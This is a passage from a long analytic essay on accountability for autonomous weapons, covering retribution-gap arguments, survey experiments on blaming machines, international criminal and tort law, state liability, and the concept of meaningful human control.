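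It is less clear what punishment* adds to retraining. A robot learns nothing from being destroyed. The essay admits that engineers could build robots that felt machine guilt as soon as somebody told them they had done wrong, in which case the army would not need to punish them. The remaining purpose is public condemnation, which depends on people taking the punishment seriously. A widow might not if the army scrapped one aircraft while several hundred others flew with the same software. Withdrawing all of them would be a more serious response, but the army would bear the loss, and it ought to withdraw them anyway if the software was dangerous.

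This dispute comes from a disagreement about what "deserving" means. Sparrow holds that a guilty machine must be able to lose something that matters to it, whereas the essay holds that it must be able to respond to criticism in the right way. Someone who accepts the essay's definition can therefore call a robot blameworthy without disagreeing with Sparrow about its feelings.

### Wanting a culprit

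When nobody deserves punishment, people may still want to punish somebody. Danaher (2016) named this mismatch in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. He was writing about everyday machines such as self-driving cars, and did not object to their use. He argues that people look for someone to blame for harm, and that robots will cause more harm as they do more work. The robots lack the mental states that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Even if the makers are partly at fault, each member of a large team may deserve far less blame than a death seems to call for.

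Danaher cites evidence that people are natural retributivists. They will punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to fit the penalty to the offender's guilt rather than to what would deter others. He accepts that a retribution gap is not unjust by the standards of desert, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worries that people may blame somebody who took every reasonable care, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. He adds that opponents of retribution may find people more willing to listen to them, which would be bad only from the point of view of those who believe in retribution.

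The self-driving car accident that killed Elaine Herzberg may have set off a reaction of this kind. Afterwards, people in a city near Phoenix, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, points out that the vans were a different model from the car that killed her and belonged to a different company. He suspects scapegoating, but admits that nobody can be certain what motivated the attackers.

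People might fill the gap by punishing the machine. Danaher recalls a scene in the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people can get satisfaction from that, an army could presumably arrange a more formal punishment for a drone. But manufacturers would then have an incentive to design machines that attract blame, to avoid it themselves. Danaher also doubts that the satisfaction would last. After the financial crisis of 2008, the public wanted individual bankers punished and was not satisfied with fines on banks.

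### Whom people blame in experiments

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested people's reactions to Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after checks on attention and language (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In the story participants read, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Each participant was randomly assigned a version in which the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an artificial intelligence "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

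Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a machine. They held the human pilot more responsible than the machine, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, the machine's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Participants blamed the general more when he had sent the machine, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human and machine versions.

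People therefore seem to move some of the blame up the chain of command when the pilot is a machine and leave some with the machine. If they had shared Sparrow's view, they would have held neither responsible. But the experiment used only one story, and Kneer and Christen asked about responsibility rather than punishment.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) did ask about punishment in a larger experiment, reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They gave 3,315 US residents a story, set in either war or medicine, in which a human, a robot or an AI program did harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 2.41 for humans and 1.42 for machines. They rated the humans' awareness of what they were doing at 1.92 and the machines' at 0.54. The published averages combine the war and medical stories, so they do not show whether people are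 harsher towards weapons.

The same participants doubted that punishment would deter the machine (an average of −0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89), but they were more hopeful that it would reform the machine (0.55). Those who believed in deterrence or retribution were somewhat keener to punish, while those who believed most in reform were no keener than anyone else. So although people find reform the most plausible purpose of punishing a machine, it does not seem to be why they want the machine punished. This is a difficulty for The Gradient's essay, which relies heavily on the robot's ability to revise its values.

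Participants in both surveys had nothing at stake. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran a laboratory experiment with real money, though on a task unrelated to war. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own score or a stand-in's would determine another player's pay. The stand-in was either another participant or an algorithm set to perform as well as the participants did. The affected player could then raise or cut the chooser's pay. When the stand-in did badly, players were more lenient towards those who had relied on the algorithm than towards those who had relied on a person. When it did well, there was no difference.

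Kneer and Christen describe this as consistent with their own results, because their participants blamed a general who sent a machine less than they blamed a human pilot. But an officer deciding what to send would compare the blame she would get in each case, and their general got more blame after sending the machine than after sending the pilot. The two sets of results may differ because EMEX2 committed an atrocity, while the algorithm only got some puzzles wrong. People may think that an officer should have guarded against the first but could not have prevented the second. If so, a commander might escape blame most easily for ordinary targeting errors, which are likely to be far more common than deliberate massacres.

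### Why a poll cannot settle who is guilty

None of this shows that EMEX2 deserves blame, because people's willingness to blame a machine varies with things that have no bearing on guilt. Danaher describes studies in which people held robots less responsible when the robots looked less human or explained what they were doing, so a manufacturer could make a drone seem guiltier by making it look more human.

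Kraaijeveld takes a more general argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. People feel that wrongdoers should suffer even if no good comes of it. This feeling comes from anger, which probably evolved because punishing people had useful results, such as discouraging them from cheating. If so, people would have the feeling even if suffering had no value of its own, so the feeling is not evidence that it does. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to resist the urge to punish when a robot does harm and nobody is at fault.

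Kraaijeveld recognises that the argument removes one reason for believing in retribution without showing that retribution is wrong. Someone might defend it on other grounds, such as Sparrow's demand for respect towards the enemy. Some philosophers tie responsibility to attitudes such as resentment, though Oimann and Tollon consider the importance of these attitudes still unsettled. Even these philosophers need the target of resentment to be appropriate, as well as one that many people would blame. The surveys are more useful for predicting the pressure on a court or ministry after a machine kills the wrong people.

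### What punishable machines would mean for a ban

If Sparrow is right about suffering, a punishable weapon would close the responsibility gap, but it would also be a person. An army might still want such weapons for their accuracy, but it would be manufacturing persons to send them to war. Someone who supported a ban because of the responsibility gap would probably support one even more strongly because of that.

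The Gradient's essay proposes a design rule instead of a complete ban. Under this rule, where innocent people may be present, it would be wrong to deploy a sophisticated robot that could not treat their innocence as a strong reason against attacking them, or could not learn from blame. The essay leaves simpler weapons to ordinary standards of risk, which would give states an odd incentive to field cruder machines to avoid the stricter rule. *Punishing Robots* rejects even a partial ban based on the impossibility of retribution. It argues that if even one type of weapon, used in one way, reduced the suffering of war, that impossibility would be no reason to oppose it.

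Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) draw the opposite conclusion in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, arguing that nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise the same right in others and face blame or punishment for violating it. Autonomous machines fail this test, so they should not have that freedom. This argument supports strict limits on autonomy without relying on Sparrow's other two claims, because it applies even if a commander is fully responsible for everything her weapon does. But it needs its own defence, since people allow guard dogs some freedom and hold their owners responsible.

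Even if a machine deserved punishment, the people around it could still be guilty. Private Green's guilt did not excuse the officers who had kept him on duty, and a general who had ignored a drone's test results would likewise share the blame for what it did. The danger is that investigators would blame the drone and look no further. A ministry could destroy it, announce that the culprit had been punished, and never ask who had approved its software.

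## What criminal and civil law can reach, 2012 to 2026

To look past a condemned drone to the people who approved and launched it, a court needs an offence that fits what those people did. The best-known argument that the law has no such offence began with Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report that the campaign group wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. When it came out, Human Rights Watch (2012) said that it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer legally responsible for a robot's actions, and that the law would deter fewer crimes as a result. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) developed this into a full argument:

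1. International law obliges states to prosecute war crimes and gives victims of human rights violations a right to a remedy. Punishment deters later crimes and recognises that somebody wronged the victims.
2. A crime needs both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. An autonomous weapon can perform the act, such as killing a surrendering soldier, but it has no intentions and so commits no crime. International courts generally try only human beings in any case.
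3. The person who launches the weapon is directly guilty only if she intended a crime.
4. Her superiors usually escape too, because they answer only for a subordinate's crime that they knew or should have known about and could have prevented or punished.
5. Victims have little chance of winning damages from the armed forces or the manufacturer.
6. A scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would help them, but it would not deter or condemn anyone.
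7. States should therefore prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

Sparrow argues that punishing anybody would be unfair, whatever the law said. Human Rights Watch argues mainly that courts would fail to hold anyone accountable under the existing rules, which states wrote and could rewrite. Even if steps 2 to 5 are right, they support a ban only if states could not fix the rules, would refuse to, or could do so only by punishing people unfairly.

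Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the argument to policing and adds that an operator could not predict or prevent an opaque deep-learning system's mistakes. The group now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and regulate the rest, with accountability as a condition of their use.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

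Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, the court may convict people only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. An officer intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, which is easy to show when she has activated a weapon. She intends a consequence, such as the death of an ambulance crew, if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a consequence requires the same awareness.

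Thinking that a death may occur is different from being aware that it will. In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the International Criminal Court's judges interpreted being aware that a consequence "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty.

Other parts of the law are less strict. The Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol criminalise certain "wilful" acts. The ICRC's commentary says that a person acts wilfully if she intends the result or is reckless, meaning that she is not certain of the result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". In 2000 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise held that recklessness, which it likened to serious criminal negligence, was enough for grave breaches of the Conventions, though ordinary carelessness is not.

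The wording of Article 30 requires more than recklessness, although *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) describes the general rule for war crimes as intent or recklessness and treats Article 30 as extending that rule to every serious violation. An officer who took a terrible risk might therefore be convicted by a national court that applied the older standard, under which recklessness is enough, but acquitted by the International Criminal Court.

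Crootof thinks a programmer who deliberately built a weapon to kill civilians would clearly be guilty of a war crime, and so would an officer who recklessly sent a weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers into a city. She finds it harder to assign guilt when a weapon does something that looks like a war crime, such as sinking a cruise ship, and nobody was even reckless. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counts the launching officer as directly guilty only if she intended a crime. That is roughly right for the International Criminal Court, but it leaves out officers who launch a weapon recklessly. Officers in a hurry are much more likely to be reckless than to intend a crime, so it matters a good deal which court hears the case.

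### A weapon that errs in 2 per cent of launches

Suppose that a munition wrongly hits civilians in 2 per cent of launches, that its commander knows this rate from the test report, and that launches are independent of one another. The chance of at least one wrongful hit in *n* launches is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 64 per cent for 50 launches. For 500 launches, the commander should expect about ten wrongful hits, and the chance of none is about 1 in 24,000.

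Whether she "knew" depends on what the prosecutor charges. She was 98 per cent confident that launch 212 would not hit civilians, so if the charge concerns that launch, on the strict reading of Article 30 she did not know that it would. But she was practically certain that the campaign as a whole would kill civilians. Prosecutors normally charge particular attacks, so her knowledge about the campaign may never count against her. It would count if she had released all 500 munitions on a single order, even though the danger to civilians would be the same.

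An army could also divide the launches among 50 officers. Each would launch ten times, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful hit. None of them would know that civilians were going to die, but whoever approved the whole campaign would.

Even if the commander were certain that some civilians would die, that would not make her a criminal. She aimed at soldiers, and the law of war allows civilian deaths that are not excessive. A prosecutor would have to show that she knew an attack would be indiscriminate or would do excessive harm. If each wrongful hit kills five people, each launch kills an average of 0.1 people. That may be acceptable if the target is a missile battery about to fire on a town, but not if it is a lone sentry. If a more accurate munition, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, was available and would also have worked, she probably breached the duty to take precautions,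 but the Rome Statute does not make that breach a war crime in itself.

The recklessness standard looks more promising for a prosecutor, because the commander accepted a 2 per cent risk every time. But a literal reading of "accepts the possibility" would convict nearly everyone who has fired artillery near a village. A court would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable where she took it, since a 2 per cent risk could be reckless beside a market but sensible in a desert. Twentieth-century courts had to do much the same with inaccurate bombs.

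Real commanders may not have such a clear figure. A munition with a 2 per cent error rate has about a 13 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 100 test launches. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 2 per cent, testers would need about 150 consecutive launches without a mistake, in conditions like those of the battlefield. A strict knowledge requirement gives armies an incentive to test less, because commanders who know less are harder to convict.

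### Why a drone is an awkward subordinate

Command responsibility seems to avoid this problem because it also covers people who should have known of a crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, punish them or report them to the authorities.

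Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles to applying command responsibility. The most basic is that the doctrine holds a superior responsible for somebody else's crime. A drone cannot form an intention, so it commits no crime for its commander to answer for. The doctrine is relevant only if the drone is seen as a kind of soldier, because nobody would ask whether the commander had supervised a mere weapon properly. Crootof cites the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who thinks a commander's liability for an autonomous weapon would be closer to direct responsibility.

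The doctrine still covers the people involved. If a lieutenant recklessly launches the munition at a crowded road, and recklessness is enough for the crime, the lieutenant is the guilty subordinate. A colonel who should have known and did nothing could be convicted in the ordinary way. There is a gap only when no human subordinate has committed a crime.

The second obstacle is proving what the commander knew. The Yugoslav tribunal required that a superior have information alarming enough to prompt further inquiry, and did not punish her for failing to seek it out. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful attack would put a commander on notice about every robot of the same model. If they run the same software, it surely should, and more clearly than one soldier's crime would put her on notice about the rest of the platoon. Crootof argues that a general awareness that the weapon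 can act unpredictably should not count as notice, because commanders always know that soldiers might commit crimes. A measured error rate is much more specific than that awareness. A commander who avoided reading the report of that rate would also have a weaker defense under Article 28's "should have known" standard than under the tribunal's test.

The other two obstacles are the requirements that the commander be able to prevent or punish the crime and have effective control. Human Rights Watch points out that nobody can punish a robot, and that a person may be too slow to stop an attack or may have lost the radio link. That is true of an attack already under way, but a commander who learns of several wrongful hits can prevent the next one by grounding the remaining munitions.

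Human Rights Watch's argument is stronger for the first few attacks. A soldier who commits a crime without warning is guilty even if the commander is not, but if an autonomous weapon carries out the same kind of attack, there may be nobody to convict until someone has been alerted to the danger. Counting test results as a warning would shorten this period, but would not remove it if the weapon had passed good tests.

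### Making carelessness a crime

Several lawyers have proposed filling the gap by punishing negligence. Geoffrey Corn, an American military law scholar, suggested "procurement responsibility", which would hold the officials who buy and approve a weapon accountable for failures they could have foreseen. Crootof reduces these proposals to a single rule, under which a person would be liable if she had effective control of an autonomous weapon, knew or had reason to know that it tended to break the law of war, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

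There is some precedent for punishing negligence in war. In 1921 a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence. He had passed on an order to kill all enemy wounded, wrongly believing that a superior had given it. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently, and American military law punishes people who cause a death by failing to take reasonable care. *Mind the Gap* concentrates on international criminal law, but an officer who is not guilty of a war crime may still be guilty of an ordinary crime under her own country's law.

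Crootof opposes extending war crimes to negligence. She borrows the legal scholar John Coffee's idea that criminal law prohibits conduct, while tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs, puts a price on it. War is full of fatal accidents, and if negligence were enough for a war crime, she argues, every commander would be a war criminal. Prosecutors would then bring no cases or only politically convenient ones. She also doubts that states could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since it would be odd to punish a careless drone launch and excuse a careless air strike that killed as many people.

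Her warning is fair for ordinary negligence but weaker for gross negligence. Many countries already punish negligent killing without making criminals of all their officers, and a court could convict only for a very serious departure from normal care. The oddity about air strikes might also be a reason to prosecute the worst of them.

Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, looked for new frameworks for individual responsibility instead of giving up on criminal law. The existing doctrine of innocent agency, also called perpetration through another, seems suited to machines. If a man has an unsuspecting child deliver poisoned sweets that kill his enemy, the man is guilty of murder. Similarly, an officer who used a drone to massacre civilians would be guilty of the massacre, although the drone could not be. The doctrine deals with the worry that the machine's "decision" comes between the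 officer and the deaths. It does not help with the hard case, in which a careful officer, unlike the poisoner, did not intend murder.

### Programmers, manufacturers and immunity

Programmers are harder to prosecute because they are further from the killing. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and a programmer may finish her work years before the war begins. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that opaque and adaptive software makes it very difficult to prove intent or negligence by developers, commanders or users. Human Rights Watch adds that the operator and the many programmers would blame each other. Crootof is unconvinced by this last point because courts regularly resolve such disputes.

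In the United States, most civil claims would fail before anyone examined the software. Human Rights Watch chose American law as its test because American courts are unusually welcoming to people who sue. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents, and the Federal Tort Claims Act, which gives general consent, has exceptions that protect the armed forces:

- Discretionary functions: nobody can sue over policy choices, which would probably include the choice of a weapon.
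- Combatant activities: nobody can sue over fighting in wartime. American courts applied this to the families of passengers on Iran Air 655, although the United States and Iran were not formally at war.
- Foreign countries: nobody can sue over harm that occurred abroad, even if officials planned the operation in the United States.

British law is a little more open. The UK Supreme Court let the families of soldiers killed in Iraq sue the government, but said high-level policy and decisions made in the heat of battle would remain protected.

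American manufacturers share much of this protection. A contractor is immune if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide dangers that the government was unaware of. This rule defeated a claim against the maker of a helicopter that crashed and killed a serviceman. It would not protect a company whose designs the military approved without real review, or one that sold an off-the-shelf product. A start-up that designs a drone with its own money might therefore be more exposed to liability than a traditional contractor. But manufacturers also benefit from the combatant activities exception, which protected the maker of the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system and the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti-Saudi border.

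Without immunity, a victim could try to prove that the weapon was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect if it does not match its design. A court can infer such a defect when a car's brakes fail, but not when a weapon kills a civilian, because a weapon working exactly as designed may lawfully kill civilians in an attack on a military target. American courts have also been reluctant to apply the concept of a manufacturing defect to software, because nothing tangible is manufactured.

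A product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. Others compare the product's risks with its benefits and ask whether a safer design was available. Human Rights Watch says there would be few similar weapons to compare at first. Comparison should become easier as more companies sell them. If two drones do the same job and one hits civilians four times as often, a victim's lawyer would have an obvious argument that a safer design was available, provided the armies released the figures.

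Human Rights Watch also notes that if manufacturers were liable, operators who expected them to bear the blame might use autonomous weapons in riskier places than they would use other weapons. This is a reason to keep users liable as well, but it does not justify exempting manufacturers.

### Making the state pay

A court can hold a state responsible without finding any individual guilty. Crootof argues that international law should attribute an autonomous weapon's actions to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is more like a rifle or a soldier. If an attack was unlawful, the state must make full reparation by restoring what it can, paying compensation, and acknowledging or apologising for the wrong. Even *Mind the Gap* accepts that state responsibility would be relatively easy to establish, but it objects that no individual would suffer any penalty.

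Crootof thinks states neglect this form of responsibility partly because people now call every terrible act in war a war crime, which suggests there must be a villain. She proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of international humanitarian law that make the state responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. The United States paid compensation for the Iranian airliner but would not admit fault while Iran was calling the attack a massacre. Crootof suspects states object more to the accusation than to the payment. She points out that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

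Crootof proposes strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which the state pays for the harm even if everybody took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, victims bear the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault, and must prove what went wrong inside software they have never seen. Strict liability places that cost on the state, which chose to use the weapon. It also gives the state a financial reason to launch 50 munitions instead of 500, because the state pays for every wrongful hit. Under negligence, the state could avoid paying by being careful, however many it launched. She would reduce the payment only if the state could show that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

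How much this changes an army's behaviour depends on the payment per victim. In the example of the 500 launches, ten wrongful hits that each killed five people would cause 50 deaths. At the rate the United States paid for each passenger on the Iranian airliner, compensation would total about $10.7 million, or $21,300 per launch, which an army buying cheap drones in bulk would notice. At $3,000 per victim, the amount one injured nurse received after the Kunduz strike, it would be $300 per launch, and the army would probably treat it as a minor running cost. Paying compensation also does not show that a state would stop the launches. The scheme assumes that a certain number of wrongful deaths is acceptable if the state compensates for them, which is the attitude that Sparrow finds disrespectful.

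Another weakness of the 2016 proposal is that it covers only violations, so a bereaved family would get nothing if the munition had passed good tests, the commander had taken every feasible precaution and the mistaken hit was a lawful accident. Crootof (2022), in a later article also titled *War Torts*, proposes that states pay for lawful harm as well. She points out that at present nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. On this view, the most important gap is much older than autonomous weapons, and closing it would also help the families of people killed by ordinary bombs.

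Somebody would still have to bring the case. Crootof imagines a special tribunal with independent "International Representative Plaintiffs", who would sue states on behalf of victims who could not afford to, or whose governments preferred to stay quiet. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can act only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. In 2016 only 72 of 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

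### Whether existing law is enough

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* objects that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability. In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Charles Dunlap (2016), a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, replies that this standard is impossible to meet for any weapon. He thinks the law already has sufficient tools for cases where accountability is appropriate. Autonomous weapons are subject to the same rules as other weapons, and he would rather develop norms for controlling them than ban them.

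Dunlap is right about the word "guarantees", and the record of earlier mistaken killings supports him, but it gives less support to his claim that the tools are sufficient. Crootof, who also opposes a ban, examined the same tools and found that none of the criminal ones fits an accident that nobody caused intentionally or recklessly. The two can agree if Dunlap means that punishment is not appropriate for such an accident, in which case the law has no gap there but does not guarantee the victim anything.

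In his reply to *Losing Humanity*, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt argues that legal difficulties with autonomous weapons do not by themselves justify a ban. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder someone with it. In 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful where there are no civilians, such as in remote parts of the sea. Schmitt adds that people are always involved, since a designer or operator has to set the limits within which the weapon works. Crootof similarly argues that the law has never made a weapon's lawfulness depend on whether someone could be punished for its effects.

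This is hard to fault as a description of current law. But Human Rights Watch was asking for a new treaty, and states may prohibit a weapon that is now lawful. The group replied that limits on where armies may use a weapon tend to fail under pressure. Supporters of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used to say that armies could fire them at lone targets in empty deserts, but even generally responsible armies went on to use them widely in populated areas.

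Replying to Heller (2023), Bo (2025) rejects the idea that mistaken attacks will always leave gaps in accountability, and disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be more accurate than people, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Accuracy bears on accountability because an officer who trusts a weapon without good evidence of its accuracy makes a mistake of her own. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) is more pessimistic, because intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when a mistaken attack was caused by a malfunction or something the software had learned.

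### What new law could change

States could close several of these gaps with new rules, without deciding whether a machine is an agent. They could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon with gross disregard for known or easily discoverable error rates, and specify that the crime covers a whole campaign as well as a single launch. That would reach the senior officer who approved 500 launches and left each of her subordinates with a small share of the risk. Because the offence would not need a guilty subordinate, it would avoid the puzzle about command responsibility. Legislators could also lift the immunity of contractors who conceal or fail to look for defects, and make the state pay for wrongful hits without proof of fault.

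Other problems concern evidence, and even the best statute would not solve them. A prosecutor has to learn what the tests showed, who read the results, which version of the software was running and what the sensors recorded. New rules could require armies to keep these records, and the legal reviews that states carry out before adopting a weapon would be a natural place to start. But most of the records would be secret and held by the army under investigation. Even if a court ordered their release, a family in another country could hardly afford the experts needed to interpret them.

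A willing government could do a great deal without changing the law. The United States could try its own officers for negligent killing, and any state could accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. After the Kunduz hospital strike, commanders knew who had fired and why, and still chose reprimands. If governments will not use existing offences against people who aimed at a hospital, they may not use a new offence for careless drone launches either. And if the weapon was well tested and everyone took proper care, no court could fairly convict anybody under a new offence.

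## Meaningful human control: the idea and its tests, 2013 to 2026

A court judges a launch only after people have died, when it is too late to show the commander test results she never saw. The demand for meaningful human control is meant to work before an attack. If armies may attack only when someone knows enough and can do enough to be held responsible for the result, there should be no responsibility gap.

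Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. A month earlier a defence minister, Lord Astor, had promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise but compared it with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine. According to that document, it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors, and firing this way could be entirely legal.

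The minister and the doctrine did not strictly contradict each other, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. If that counts as control, every weapon is under control and the promise rules out none of them. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to close this loophole. It asked that the people planning each attack have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, that a person take a positive step to start the attack, and that those people be accountable for the outcome.

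Article 36 (2016) derived the idea from two premises: that hardly anyone accepts a machine that uses force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding why, is not really in control. The group said it had always offered the phrase as a way to organise the debate, and that other adjectives would be just as vague as "meaningful" until governments defined them. The United States has kept to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and UN negotiators to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

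The phrase's vagueness helped it spread, since governments that disagreed about a ban could all say they favoured human control. It also let them drop an important part of the original demand. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that Article 36 had asked for control "over individual attacks", and that others were using the phrase without those words. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November during the Geneva conference, urges states to preserve meaningful human control over "the use of force". A general who approves 500 launches with one signature has some control over the use of force, but very little over any single launch.

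### How control is supposed to close the gap

Sparrow's argument depends on the premise that an officer's orders do not determine what her weapon does. A requirement of meaningful human control bans the weapons for which that premise is true and makes it false, or nearly so, for every weapon that armies may still use. The requirement is therefore partly a ban and partly a condition on use. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) calls for both, with a ban on systems that make meaningful control impossible and a rule that other systems be used only under such control.

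But the original three requirements wrongly listed accountability as part of control. If control is supposed to explain why it is fair to hold an officer accountable, it cannot consist partly of holding her accountable. An army could meet the third requirement just by naming her as the accountable person. The 2024 comments improve on this by saying that users must have control if accountability is to be fair, so the knowledge and the power to act have to come first.

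Meaningful human control ensures that there is a human decision worth examining, but not that someone is to blame, since a careful officer may still kill a farmer through bad luck.

### Predictability, information, time and space

By 2016 Article 36 had expanded its list. The technology should be predictable, reliable and clear enough for its users to understand. The commander needs accurate information about her objective, the weapon and the place where she will use it. She must make her judgement near enough in time to the attack that this information is still true, and on longer missions she may need a way to stop the weapon. Both the commander and the people who built and maintained the system should be accountable.

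Existing weapons meet some of these conditions. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats, describes sensor-fused artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155. A commander chooses the area, and the shell searches it and strikes the first object that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. She does not choose which object it strikes, and a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine. Her control comes from the small size of the area and the short time between choosing it and the explosion.

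The group argues that, in places of similar complexity, a larger area or a longer mission always means less control, because more things can enter or leave without the commander's knowledge. The open sea is simpler than a town, so a commander may understand a large stretch of water better than a few streets.

The meaning of "attack" also matters, because the law requires people to judge each attack, but a single attack can include several strikes on several objects. If armies came to treat a week of searching for and striking targets across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start would formally satisfy the law. The NGO Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the concept in this way. It doubts that national weapons reviews would prevent this, since the reviewers would be applying the broadened concept.

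The draft that a UN expert group discussed in 2024 turned much of this into limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, the scale and the number of engagements. It also included a way for an operator to deactivate the weapon or for the weapon to disable itself. Article 36 supported the limits but warned against treating an off switch as a solution in itself. Article 36 also wanted a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because whether someone is a lawful target depends on circumstances that a sensor profile cannot capture.

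### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain what control is and why it should make anyone responsible, which a list of limits does not do. They drew on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people control their own actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is really her own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger outside needs help and still be unable to leave the house. Her mind causes her to stay in, but her way of deciding does not respond to the reason for going out.

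Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines working together. Their first condition, tracking, is that the whole system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Testing this means asking what the system would do if the facts were different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in snow. A weapon could pass its trials in the same way, by responding to something that happened to appear alongside tanks on the test range.

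The second condition, tracing, requires that people be able to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the current version, in which somebody must be able to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

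The theory counts the operators, their training and their procedures as parts of the system, along with the weapon. It also holds that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things, because the people whose reasons it follows may be wicked or mistaken. This is an advantage for accountability, because if a general uses a perfectly obedient weapon to massacre villagers, the general is clearly the person to try.

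Kozlovski raises a difficulty for tracking, which is that reasons do not always favour a single best action. If a rocket launcher is parked near a farmhouse with a family inside, two conscientious commanders might weigh the launcher against the family and reach opposite decisions, and the rule of proportionality gives them no formula. A weapon that fires and one that does not might both seem to respond to the relevant reasons. Somebody still has to choose whether to fire, and if no officer does, the outcome will depend on whatever threshold an engineer happened to set.

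### One munition over one area for 30 minutes

Suppose a commander wants to destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. She sends a loitering munition to circle for 30 minutes over a square of farmland two kilometres on each side. It carries one warhead and dives on the first vehicle whose shape and heat match the profile of a launcher. In tests, it mistook one civilian lorry in 20 for a launcher.

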